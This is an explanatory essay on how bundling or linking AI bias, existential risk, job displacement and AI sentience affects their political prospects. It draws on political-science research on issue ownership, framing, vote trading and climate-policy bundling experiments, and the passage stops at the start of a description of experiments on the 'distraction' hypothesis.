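# How linking AI bias, existential risk, job loss and AI sentience affects their political prospects

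## The four concerns and the ways they can be linked

Four concerns about artificial intelligence (AI) have become political causes. People worry that AI systems discriminate, that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently escape human control, and that it will take people's work. A much less common concern is that an AI system might be able to suffer, or that the law will come to treat it as if it could. Each cause has its own advocates and favored laws, but the causes repeatedly appear together in bills and campaigns, and voters connect them because they hear about all of them under the single word "AI". Political scientists have long studied the effects of linking causes, and their work supports conflicting expectations. A link can bring allies to a cause that could not win by itself, but it can also bring that cause new opponents.

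AI bias, or algorithmic discrimination, means automated decisions that disadvantage people by race, sex or another protected trait. A standard example is a hiring program that is trained on years of mostly male hires and then gives lower scores to women's applications. Civil rights organizations and academic researchers who audit such systems have done the most to raise the issue, usually with help from legislators on the left. They want laws that require companies to test their systems for unequal results, tell people when a decision about them was automated, and let them appeal to a person.

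Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Philosophers and computer scientists raised it first. In May 2023, the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Laws aimed at this risk apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They call for safety testing, protection against theft and reports of serious incidents, and the strictest call for a halt to development.

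Labor displacement is the loss of jobs or working hours because AI does the work. Unions are the natural advocates for the workers affected. The Writers Guild of America, which represents Hollywood screenwriters, struck in 2023 partly over AI and won contract limits on how studios may use it. Proposals include advance notice of layoffs, money for retraining, taxes on automation and rules requiring a human driver in self-driving trucks. Many of these proposals would bind employers rather than the companies that build AI, so a labor bill and a safety bill may face quite different opponents.

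AI sentience is the capacity of an AI system to have experiences that feel good or bad to it. Philosophers of mind and scholars of animal welfare have written the most about it, and it reached the newspapers in 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. People who think AI sentience is possible may want research into it and some legal protection against mistreatment. Others want an AI personhood ban, which is a law or pledge never to treat AI systems as legal persons. Idaho and Utah have passed such laws. A legislator can support a ban without having a view on AI sentience, for instance to stop a company from blaming its software for harm the company caused.

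### Association, bundling and coalition

People can link two of these concerns in three ways, which are easy to run together.

An association is a link that voters or legislators make between two concerns, whether or not any bill combines them. For example, a voter who has seen the phrase "AI safety" only in stories about chatbots refusing to tell certain jokes may think a bill on catastrophic risk is about speech, even though nothing in it deals with speech.

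Issue bundling puts several concerns into one bill, order or platform, so people must accept or reject them together. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told federal agencies to collect safety test results from developers of powerful models, act against algorithmic discrimination and study AI's effects on workers. President Trump cancelled all these instructions at once when he revoked the order in January 2025.

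In a coalition, groups with different main concerns act together for or against a measure. In 2025, for example, child-safety advocates, unions, civil rights organizations and people worried about catastrophic risk all opposed a proposal in Congress to freeze state AI laws. They did not have to agree on what those laws should contain.

Coalitions in a legislature often rest on logrolling, or vote trading, in which each side supports a measure it cares little about to win one it cares about more. Bundling measures together can achieve the same result without an explicit bargain. Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, notes that one line of research treats a bundle as "implicit" vote trading, since everyone who votes for it accepts the parts they dislike to get the rest.

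### Issue ownership and framing

Linking one concern to another can help or hurt it, depending partly on which party voters already associate with the other concern. Issue ownership is the public's tendency to associate an issue with one party, or to trust that party more to handle it. Petrocik (1996) built a theory of voting on this idea in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*. Petrocik argues that campaigns matter because they set the criteria voters use to choose, so candidates stress issues on which they have the advantage and their opponents are less well regarded. For example, a Democrat would rather campaign on civil rights than on border security, while a Republican would prefer the opposite.

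Voters can associate an issue with a party without trusting the party to handle it. *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership* (Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch, 2012) used survey evidence from Belgium to measure the spontaneous connection voters make between an issue and a party. It found that this association was distinct from voters' judgment of the party's competence and had its own effect on the vote. On AI bias, for example, a Republican voter may well think of Democrats on hearing the words "algorithmic discrimination" but have no confidence in how Democrats would deal with it.

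It is less clear how easily these perceptions change. In two experiments that the same three researchers report in *The limits of issue ownership dynamics*, a party's messages about an issue improved its reputation for competence among people who already liked the party, but not among people who disliked it. Researchers have often argued that the link between a party and an issue is harder to change than the judgment of competence, though *The (in)stability of voters' perceptions of competence and associative issue ownership* points out that earlier work had never compared the two directly. If they are right, an early association between a party and an AI concern could last.

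Framing instead means presenting an issue so that some considerations weigh more than others in a person's judgment. In their 2007 review of framing, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe an attitude as a weighted sum: a person rates a proposal on each consideration that comes to mind, multiplies each rating by the importance of that consideration, and adds up the results. Suppose a legislator rates a rule on testing frontier models at +2 for national security and −3 for its cost to industry. If security carries 70 percent of the weight and cost 30 percent, the total is 1.4 − 0.9 = +0.5, and the legislator leans toward yes. If the debate shifts emphasis from security to cost, so that the weights become 40 and 60 percent, the total is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0, and the legislator leans toward no without having learned any new facts or changed either rating.

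### Adding an issue to a dispute

Elections bundle issues whether or not anyone intends it, because each citizen casts one vote for a candidate's whole platform. Besley and Coate (2008) show in *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* that policy on a single issue can therefore end up far from what most citizens want. Their remedy is the citizens' initiative, which puts one law directly on the ballot so that people can vote on it separately. An AI rule with broad but mild support could easily be neglected in this way, because few people will change their vote over it. Voters who agree with different parties on different issues must choose based on the issue that matters more to them. The literature presumes that for most of these voters this is the economic issue, according to *Issue-bundling*, which tests that presumption in an American survey experiment. If the presumption holds, labor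 displacement should be more likely than the other three AI concerns to decide votes.

Politicians also add issues on purpose. The political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetics" for the art of winning by rearranging a choice. Unlike rhetoric, which converts people by argument, heresthetics structures the situation so that they accept the outcome willingly (Riker 1984, *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*). Riker's example is the dispute over how to choose the American president. Early in the Constitutional Convention of 1787, the state delegations voted 8 to 2 to let Congress elect him. By September they had rejected that method 8 to 2, with one delegation split. The delegates who wanted a president independent of Congress had never had the votes for their first choice, a popular election, so they allied with the small states, whose main worry was being outweighed by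 the large ones.

Then John Rutledge of South Carolina, who supported the winning side, made the mistake of moving that the two houses elect the president in a joint ballot. His motion passed 7 to 4, but it would have diluted the small states' equal vote in the Senate, and their delegates at once treated it as an attack on the Senate. This turned the dispute about electing the president into one about the power of small states, an issue on which Rutledge had already lost. The convention deadlocked, and a committee wrote the compromise that became the electoral college.

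Riker admits that a single anecdote cannot establish a general law, and much of the story about who planned what is inference. His better-known case is also disputed. It holds that the northern Whigs, the weaker party before the American Civil War, looked for an issue that would split the Democrats and found slavery. This summary of his account comes from a critic, Mackie (2009), in *Unmanipulating the manipulation*. *The Heresthetic of Local Government Amalgamation*, a study of council mergers in Australia by Drew, Endo and Noguchi, concedes that scholars contest some of Riker's facts and that attempts to test the theory have been inconclusive. It still advises a winning side to keep new issues out, and a losing side to keep trying them until one appeals to a majority, preferably one that adds to its original case without undercutting it. By that advice, the sponsor of an AI safety bill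 with a secure majority should turn down every offer to widen it, while a sponsor who is twenty votes short has reason to consider such offers.

### Two votes in a 100-seat legislature

A numerical example shows why the advice differs. Suppose a legislature of 100 members is considering a bias rule and a safety rule aimed at catastrophic risk. Each member gives each rule a positive or negative score and votes for any bill whose scores add up to more than zero. A bill passes with a simple majority.

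| Members | Bias rule | Safety rule | Both together | Vote on the bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bias supporters | +3 | −1 | +2 | Yes |
| 25 safety supporters | −1 | +3 | +2 | Yes |
| 45 opponents | −1 | −1 | −2 | No |

The bias rule loses 30 to 70 on its own, and the safety rule loses 25 to 75, but together they pass 55 to 45. Each group of supporters still mildly dislikes the other's rule, but accepts it because it values its own rule three times as much as it dislikes the other.

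The result depends on that ratio. If the safety supporters disliked the bias rule at −4 instead of −1, the bundle would be worth −1 to them, they would vote against it, and it would lose 30 to 70. The result also depends on the voting procedure. An opponent could move to strike the safety rule from the bill. The bias supporters would rather have their own rule alone (+3) than the pair (+2), and the opponents would rather have one rule than two. If everyone votes by those preferences, the amendment passes 75 to 25, and the bias rule alone then loses 30 to 70. So the bundle beats doing nothing, the bias rule alone beats the bundle, and doing nothing beats the bias rule alone. Riker found the same kind of cycle in the votes of 1787. The alliance survives only if the bias supporters anticipate this defeat and vote to keep a safety rule they dislike, or if the chamber forbids amendments.

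It is tempting to call such a bargain good for everyone, since it lets strong feelings count. In this example the scores of all 100 members do add up to a gain: 55 members gain 2 each and 45 lose 2 each, which makes +20. But lower the value of each group's favorite rule from +3 to +2. The bundle still passes 55 to 45, and the total is now 55 − 90 = −35. Jones studied the general question with a model of voters who trade votes on two issues without knowing what their partners want. The expected value of a trade to a voter is

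E = 2|u₁| × P(A) × P(C|A) − 2|u₂| × P(B) × P(D|B)

where u₁ is the voter's stake in the issue on which she gains a vote and u₂ her stake in the one she gives up. A and B are the events that her partner disagrees with her on the first and on the second issue. C is the event that the vote she gains swings the first result, and D that the vote she gives away swings the second. A trader can therefore bargain hard and get nothing, because the partner already agreed with her or because the vote was never close. Jones finds that trading lowers the welfare of the whole group in most scenarios, with exceptions that depend on how strong feelings are distributed.

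Now change the legislature.

| Members | Bias rule | Safety rule | Both together | Vote on the bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 supporters of both rules | +3 | +1 | +4 | Yes |
| 30 supporters of safety only | −2 | +1 | −1 | No |
| 40 opponents | −1 | −1 | −2 | No |

This time the safety rule passes on its own, 60 to 40, but the bundle fails, 30 to 70. The members who support only the safety rule decide the outcome, and they dislike the bias rule twice as much as they like the safety rule. If they had valued the bias rule at −0.5, the bundle would have passed 60 to 40.

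Opponents can exploit this. The 40 members who want neither rule could join the 30 who want both in voting to add the bias rule to the safety bill. The addition would pass 70 to 30, and the enlarged bill would then fail. When a bill gains a new subject shortly before it fails, the vote on the addition will not always show whether the person who added it supported or opposed the bill.

The decisive difference between the two legislatures is what the sponsors could lose by bundling. In the first, neither rule could pass alone, so the sponsors had nothing to lose. In the second, they risked the safety rule's majority to add a rule that only 30 members wanted. Most bills in the United States Senate need 60 votes to end debate, so the first bundle's 55 votes would not be enough there, while the second example's safety rule would have barely enough.

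The final vote on a bundle is also poor evidence of support for its parts. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, construct a case in which five voters pass three measures together although two of the three lack a majority. In another, seven voters unanimously reject a bundle of nine measures although seven of the nine have majority support. They assume that every voter cares equally about every measure, so these results don't depend on the differences in intensity behind the examples above. They do not regard bundling as harmful in itself, since random bundles benefit the group slightly on average in their simulations. The danger arises when someone who knows the votes in advance chooses which measures to combine.

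### Four rival predictions

In both tables the scores stay fixed. Jones and colleagues similarly assume that a voter's view of one measure does not depend on what happens to another. Associating two issues can make this assumption false. If a bias provision makes members see the safety rule beside it as the other party's project, the +1 in the safety column may fall. Four predictions about AI politics differ mainly on whether the scores move and in which direction.

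One way the concerns can be linked is crowding out. Drew and colleagues stress that people can weigh only a few issues at a time, so attention to one AI concern reduces attention to the others. The best-known version is the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms AI does now. If it holds, people who have just read about extinction should rate discrimination as less pressing than other people do, and bias provisions should shrink in bills where safety provisions grow.

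The opposite prediction is that the concerns strengthen each other. Each one gives people a reason to distrust AI companies or to want some public control over them, and a person who accepts one reason may be more willing to accept another. Surveys that find the same people worrying about everything do not show that one concern leads to another, since some people worry more than others in general. Testing the prediction requires an experiment that randomly assigns which messages people see, as researchers have done on climate policy and race.

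Inherited partisanship follows from issue ownership, the tendency of voters to associate certain issues with one party. When people link a nonpartisan concern to one of these issues, they come to associate the concern with that party too. American voters associate civil rights with Democrats, so combining a safety rule with a bias rule should lose Republican support, perhaps gain some Democratic support, and widen the gap between the parties. The net effect depends on whose votes decide the outcome. In a legislature with a large Democratic majority, losing Republican votes may not affect whether the rule passes.

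Finally, a link may produce wider alliances, as in the first table, without changing what anyone thinks. Riker's own work suggests limits to this. His colleagues Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle explain in *William Harrison Riker* that he argued politicians who want to control what government hands out seek just enough votes to win, because they must make concessions to every additional partner. An alliance across AI concerns should then hold while the vote is close and start to drop members, or the provisions they wanted, once victory is secure.

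More than one of these accounts can be true of the same bill, because voters and legislators respond to different things. A campaign that links extinction to job loss might confuse the public but still gain a union's lobbying support. A bill's defeat doesn't by itself support any of the accounts, since a bill that failed with a bias provision might have failed without it. Better evidence comes from cases where one legislature voted on both a joint version and a separate one, or where a sponsor removed a provision and particular members changed sides.

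## What happened when other causes were combined

Campaigners were combining causes long before AI, and researchers have measured the results mostly on climate policy, welfare and health care. Most of the apparent conflict between their findings is explained by what the sponsor added. Climate plans gained support in one experiment when they came with a jobs program, and lost support in another when they came with a racial-justice measure. Lobbyists often do well by working with unlikely partners.

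A sponsor can add a benefit to the package, such as retraining. She can leave the policy as it is and add a justification, for instance that it would reduce racial inequality. Or she can find an ally, an organization that endorses the bill for its own reasons. Voters who hear about retraining can decide whether they want it. If they hear that a carbon tax promotes racial equality, they learn nothing new about the tax itself, but they may draw conclusions about who it is for and which party supports it. A committee chair sees which groups signed a letter endorsing the bill, but most voters never find out.

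### Adding a benefit

The best evidence in favor of bundling comes from climate policy. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) tested 40 climate, social and economic policies on a representative sample of 2,476 Americans. It used two conjoint experiments, in which each respondent sees packages of randomly chosen policies. One person might see a clean energy standard with a $15 minimum wage, and another the same standard with affordable housing. Because the policies are chosen at random, the difference in support between packages with and without a minimum wage gives the average effect of including one.

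Climate packages gained support, especially among people of color, when they included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee. Climate Advocacy Lab, a resource for climate campaigners, puts the gain at 6 to 14 percentage points for a job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers or unionized clean energy jobs. The increase came from Democrats, while Republican support stayed about the same. So even here, bundling raised support among people who already leaned toward the plan, which does little to help a sponsor who needs more Republican votes.

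A later experiment found no gain in support from combining policies. Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, surveyed 2,521 American adults in August and September 2021, half of them liberals and half conservatives. Everyone rated the same four climate policies: a carbon tax with revenue returned to taxpayers, research funding, tax incentives for renewable energy, and a requirement for 80 percent carbon-free electricity by 2030. A control group saw each policy alone. Four other groups saw each policy with an addition, either a social-justice measure, economic redistribution, upgrades to roads and railways, or a pause on new rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The researchers did not mention political parties. Support ran from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support).

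| Added to the climate policy | Change in average support | Liberals' support | Conservatives' support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | – | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Social justice | −0.05 | 0.725 | 0.37 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Infrastructure | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Pause on new EPA rules | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

The last two columns leave out people who called themselves only "somewhat" liberal or conservative. Only two of the overall changes, −0.05 and −0.08, are distinguishable from chance. A drop of 0.05 is equivalent to about 15 in every 100 respondents moving one step down the four-step answer scale.

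In both cases, support fell somewhat on the side that disliked the addition and barely rose on the other side. This fits poorly with a simple model of vote trading, in which people add up what they like and dislike about a package. Liberals tend to favor social-justice measures, and at 0.71 they had room to rate the package higher, but they didn't. Marshall and colleagues suggest negativity bias, the tendency to give bad features more weight than good ones, as an explanation. They did not ask respondents about the additions alone, so the experiment cannot separate people who disliked the extra measure from people who took it as a sign of what the whole package was about.

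How much the social-justice package lowers support also depends on who is voting. Among only the liberals and conservatives in the table, it lowers average support from 0.575 to about 0.55 if the two groups are the same size. If four-fifths are liberals, average support barely changes, from 0.656 to 0.654. A sponsor in a very liberal state could therefore include such a measure and lose almost no public support, but the same text could hurt a bill's chances in Congress.

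The two experiments' results are closer than they look. Bergquist and colleagues mainly tested economic benefits, and the nearest equivalent in the later study, economic redistribution, did not reduce support either. That category combined four different ideas: a tax increase on households making over $400,000, monthly cash payments, a public health insurance option and unionized clean energy jobs. Averaging them could hide a strong effect from one. A reasonable reading is that popular economic benefits rarely reduce support for a climate plan and sometimes increase it, though the size of the increase is disputed.

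European findings are mostly encouraging. The German think tank Das Progressive Zentrum (2024) reports that support for European Union climate measures appears to grow among both poorer and richer people when the measures come with social investment or compensation. *What kind of energy transition* similarly finds that social transfers and progressive financing raise support for investment in renewable energy, including among centrist voters. But low-income production workers who fear losing their jobs tend to stay opposed, even though such compensation is partly meant for them. There is also a limit to how much a sponsor can usefully add. Fesenfeld, in *The effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy*, points out that each new instrument may compensate somebody but also makes the package more complex.

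### Adding a justification

Marshall and colleagues' social-justice treatment was an actual policy, but two of its three versions only set up a commission to monitor effects on disadvantaged groups. Few respondents would expect such a commission to change their own lives, so the treatment may have worked more as a statement of purpose than as a benefit. Other experiments have tested such statements directly by keeping the policy fixed and changing only the argument for it.

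The Yale political scientists Micah English and Joshua Kalla ran the best-known of these experiments in 2021. Slow Boring's *If you want to talk about racism, talk about racism* lists the policies they tested: a $15 minimum wage, forgiveness of $50,000 in student debt, looser housing rules, the Green New Deal, Medicare for All and marijuana reform. The 5,089 participants read either a neutral description of a policy or one that argued for it in terms of class, race or both, then rated the policy on a seven-point scale. The class argument raised support by 0.09 points. According to the researchers, quoted by the blog Jabberwocking, this meant that the share of people who supported a policy at all rose by 2.1 percentage points. The racial argument and the combined one had no detectable effect.

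The effects in some groups differed from the average. *A new study involving 5,089 participants finds that anti-racism does not hurt* (Semrau, 2021) reports that the class argument and the combined argument both raised support among Democrats. The combined argument lowered support among Republicans, and independents did not respond to the racial, class or combined argument. Black respondents found the racial argument more convincing than white or Hispanic respondents did, but they found the class argument even more convincing.

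People disagreed publicly about how to summarize this result. The researchers wrote that racial framing "decreases support for race-neutral progressive policies". Campus Reform, a conservative news site, quoted that sentence, and several newspapers and commentators repeated the claim. Semrau, a columnist, objected that the data showed a backlash only among Republicans. Semrau is right about the full sample, in which racial framing had no detectable effect. But a sponsor who needs Republican votes would still care about the backlash among Republicans.

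Slow Boring points out that all six policies were race-neutral on their face. The experiment therefore tested whether it helps to bring race into an argument about something else, not whether people will support laws against discrimination, and that difference matters for AI.

Later work has complicated this result without overturning it. *Framing Intergroup Inequality as Structural Improves White American Support for Equity-Enhancing Policy* (Burns, Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on white Americans. In the first, 873 people read one of three articles and then rated policies such as a federal job guarantee on a seven-point scale. Average support was 4.59 after an article on class inequality, 4.38 after one on racial inequality and the barriers behind it, and 4.11 after one that only described the country's racial makeup. The difference between the class and racial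 inequality articles was small enough to be due to chance. So whether a message explains inequality may matter more than whether it mentions race.

But nobody in that experiment read a neutral article, so it's unclear whether the class article raised support or the demographic one lowered it. The second experiment used videos and had 756 participants. Results varied between the two studies, but the pooled data supported both of the researchers' hypotheses, that race alone lowers support and that explaining the structural causes wins some back. The researchers did not preregister either design and call the work exploratory. White samples also leave out many of the people a racial argument is meant to reach, and some experiments with more diverse groups of voters have found that combined messages work best.

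UC Law SF's *The Left's Coalition Crisis* (2026) advises progressives to recast their policies in terms of working-class values, and reports that doing so raised support for universal childcare by 27.8 points, for action on climate change by almost 24 and for a path to citizenship for immigrants by 22. These gains are more than ten times the one English and Kalla found for their class argument, possibly because the rewritten messages changed more than a sentence or two of justification. The smaller numbers are the safer guide until someone repeats the result.

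### When a policy acquires a face or a name

People taking a survey spend a minute or two on an argument. Outside surveys, they hear about a policy for months, mostly from politicians and news channels they already like or dislike, which can link the policy to other conflicts even if its text stays the same.

Tesler (2012), in *The Spillover of Racialization into Health Care*, studied this process under President Obama. In fall 2009, Americans' racial attitudes predicted their views on health care reform better than they had in surveys from the previous two decades or in interviews from before Obama became closely associated with the issue. Something else could have caused that change, so Tesler also ran experiments. Some respondents read that health care proposals were Obama's, and others that the same proposals were part of President Clinton's 1993 plan. Racial attitudes mattered significantly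 more among those who were told the proposals were Obama's. Consistent with this, polls from the two periods showed that Black and white Americans were further apart on Obama's reform than on Clinton's.

The experiment changed only the name, but in the real debate opponents also tied health care reform to race. The broadcaster Glenn Beck called it "the beginning of reparations", as Slow Boring recalls. A sponsor does not fully control which justifications people associate with her bill. According to *Racial attitudes and health care policy opinion*, recent studies confirm the link between the two among white Americans, particularly when the law is closely tied to Obama, but few researchers have looked at minorities.

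The Green New Deal, a 2019 proposal to combine climate policy with jobs and social programs, shows how quickly a bundle of causes can become tied to a party. Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal* reports that in December 2018 the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication described the plan's main ideas to voters without linking them to a party, and 64 percent of Republican voters supported them. At the time, 82 percent of the people polled had never heard the name. In January, DeSmog's *Green New Deal Has Broad Bipartisan Support* (2019) warned that Republican support would probably fall once Republicans associated the plan with Democrats, and noted that Fox News was already attacking it and its best-known advocate, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

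Republican support for the Green New Deal fell as the plan became better known. Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019), in *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal*, treated the plan's four-month rise from obscurity to prominence as a natural experiment. By April 2019, according to the same team's *Changes in Awareness of and Support for the Green New Deal* (2019), Republicans were much more familiar with the plan and much more opposed to it, especially those who had heard "a lot" about it. Democratic support stayed high. The drop among Republicans was associated with exposure to conservative media. McConnell, who studies rural voters' views of combined climate policies, notes that the phrase "Green New Deal" may by then have become a party signal in itself.

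This is only loosely a natural experiment. Nobody randomly assigned Republicans to watch Fox News, and those who follow politics closely may have been readier to oppose the plan anyway. There was also no comparison plan, and a carbon tax alone from the same sponsors might have lost Republicans just as quickly, given how partisan climate policy already was. But the episode does undermine confidence in the early poll. The 64 percent measured how people judged a description before anyone had campaigned against it, and Bergquist and colleagues' hypothetical packages also faced no opposing campaign.

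### Adding an ally

Legislators frequently bundle policies, even though voters seldom reward it. Marshall and colleagues suspect that the purpose is often logrolling, and give the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 as an example. It paired large investments in clean energy with provisions for oil and gas producers. That combination might have polled poorly, but the sponsors included the oil and gas provisions to gain the support of moderate Democrats such as Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote they needed.

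Outside groups can help in a similar way without adding anything to the bill. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) explains that a business association and a charity might lobby together to show policymakers that interests which usually conflict have found common ground. But unlike groups find it harder to agree on a position, and each may embarrass its own supporters by working with the other. Junk tested the value of diversity on 50 issues in five European countries and found that it depended on public attention. Diverse coalitions were more likely to succeed than coalitions of similar groups on prominent issues, but less likely to on issues that attracted little attention. Presumably ministers have more use for proof of broad support when they expect press coverage.

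In Congress, an ally's endorsement may matter well before any vote. Most bills never get a committee's attention. In *Prioritized Interests*, Lorenz (2020) studied which ones do, using organizations' positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Committees favored bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes. Large coalitions of similar groups had no such advantage, nor did coalitions that gave a lot of campaign money. Lorenz argues that committee leaders don't want to waste time on bills that can't pass, and they take varied support as a sign that a bill can. The pattern was stronger under divided government, which Lorenz discusses in *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, published by LegBranch. This is a correlation, though, and bills that were going to do well anyway may attract more varied supporters.

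Poorer groups have the most reason to look for such partners. Phinney's book *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) studies advocates for low-income Americans in the years before the federal welfare reform of 1996. It argues that lobbying with very different organizations gave these advocates money and contacts they lacked and showed legislators that concern about a provision was widespread. The book covers only one policy fight, and the resulting law still ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families, so whatever influence the alliances had was probably over details.

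More recent work supports the general idea, but only for some coalitions. Dwidar followed more than 20,000 organizations and 1,700 coalitions that campaigned for social, racial and economic justice. In an extract from the resulting book, *Power to the Partners* (Stanford Social Innovation Review), Dwidar concludes that coalitions reliably succeed only when their members have different specialties and they are organized to learn and adapt. Members also have to contribute work, not just their names. In *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, Heaney and Leifeld (2018) argue that members may contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they take its bipartisanship as a sign that it will win.

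Such alliances can exist even when the parties are far apart. Matt Grossmann and Casey Dominguez found that interest groups split into two party camps when they endorse candidates and give money in elections, but not in debates over legislation. The Monkey Cage's *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows* (2009), which describes their research, explains that groups may support the same policy for different reasons. In principle, then, a group can support a bill without having its own reasons written into it.

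*Power in a Union*, a study of how unexpected partnerships form, argues that such partnerships can change which issues and ideas seem to "fit together" in politics, and may eventually influence public opinion. An alliance that begins as a private arrangement among lobbyists could in time lead voters to see two causes as belonging to the same side.

### Predictions for AI, and reasons to doubt them

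This research suggests that advocates for the AI concerns would do better to add benefits to a proposal than to add reasons people might dispute. If a bill requiring safety tests for frontier models also paid to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, the climate experiments suggest that support would change little or rise modestly, mostly among Democrats. Presenting the tests as a way to fight discrimination would probably attract few new supporters and lose some Republicans.

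The same evidence gives no reason to avoid mentioning discrimination in a bill on biased hiring software, because discrimination is what that bill is about. English and Kalla's result suggests at most that its sponsor might gain a little by also describing the harm to job applicants in general. Tesler's experiments imply that a rule people come to know as one president's AI plan would likely divide them by what they think of that president, even if the other party could have written the same text.

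Junk's findings suggest that a mixed alliance, say of a union, a church group and safety researchers, would be most useful on an issue that is in the news, while a narrow group of specialists might do better on an obscure reporting requirement. If an issue becomes prominent halfway through the process, the small alliance that drafted the text may be the wrong one to defend it.

These predictions all depend on AI resembling the older issues, but it differs in at least one way. Climate rules threaten some people's jobs, and retraining compensates them. Many AI proposals would protect jobs by restricting the technology that threatens them, so the workers who stayed opposed in the climate research might support these proposals from the start.

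AI safety rules may also start with a different pattern of partisan support. Every bundling experiment described above began with climate policies that liberals liked more than conservatives did, and Marshall and colleagues say researchers still need to try the reverse. An AI safety rule that begins with similar support in both parties could lose supporters in either one, so a contested addition might reduce its support more than it did for a climate plan that conservatives were already lukewarm about.

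It is also hard to predict how voters with few settled opinions will react. Americans have argued about climate change, welfare and race for decades, so they need only a brief cue to recognize which side a proposal belongs to. Many people may not have learned to do this with AI. They might then barely notice a mention of bias in a safety bill, or it might affect them more because it is their first clue to whose bill it is. The Green New Deal offers some support for the second possibility, since few people had heard of it when opinion began to divide. But they already had opinions about climate policy and Ocasio-Cortez, which may be why they divided so quickly.

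Hardly any of these findings apply to AI sentience. The policies in these studies were meant to help people, and respondents did not doubt that low-paid workers or racial minorities can be harmed. Advocates of protections for AI systems would first have to convince voters that those systems can be harmed too.

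## Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

The distraction hypothesis assumes that people and institutions can attend to only a few problems at once, and that stories about extinction take up much of that attention because they are vivid. It also assumes that this attention is taken from biased software, lost jobs and other present harms from AI, rather than from something unrelated such as sport or climate change. If any of these assumptions is false, the conclusion doesn't follow.

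Researchers who study the harms of existing systems have made the argument most often. In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender urged readers of Scientific American to focus on the harm AI already causes instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Critics often add that talk of a distant catastrophe suits technology companies. *Big bang, low bar* discusses at length a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that advised people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, but it did not rule out a catastrophe.

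One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that extinction might attract so much attention because the books on it contain "wonderful stories". These stories make extinction easy to talk about, but that doesn't necessarily make it the greatest risk.

The usual reply is that worries reinforce one another. Psychologists have the same disagreement about other dangers. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts the "finite pool of worry", in which anxiety about one threat reduces concern about others, with the idea that worry spills over from one threat to the next. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that they had become less concerned about climate change,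 which they rated a bigger threat than COVID-19. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review, cites other studies in which climate worry, online discussion of the climate and attention to climate news all fell during the pandemic. Less attention may not mean less concern, since people can stay worried about a problem they have stopped reading about.

### Two research communities

Much of the dispute is between AI ethics researchers, who study fairness, accountability and the social effects of systems already in use, and AI safety researchers, who study how to keep more capable systems under control. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a complaint against each field. Ethics researchers object that work on improbable catastrophes takes talent, money and attention from people AI already harms, and postpones justice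 for them. The complaint against ethics research is that its calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller mapped who wrote papers with whom, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified authors by the keywords in their papers and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same category. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two fields. Ethics was slightly the larger field by their count, with 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety.

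Open hostility is rare in the research literature. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score how far each of about 3,500 papers engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4 percent as disengaged and only 32 papers as confrontational. A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, but a study of errors in face recognition, for example, has little reason to bring up extinction. They also found concerns common to both fields, including transparency and weak governance.

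The charge that talk of extinction is a distraction may partly reflect an underlying disagreement about the risk itself. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On both existential risk and jobs, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about current facts. The study covers only one podcast and compares optimists with pessimists, not ethics researchers with safety researchers. Still, someone who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely will consider almost any time spent on it wasted, unlike someone who puts the chance at 10 percent.

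### Three experiments with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the hypothesis directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total and preregistered all three, putting their hypotheses on record in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1 in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2 that May, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3 in June.

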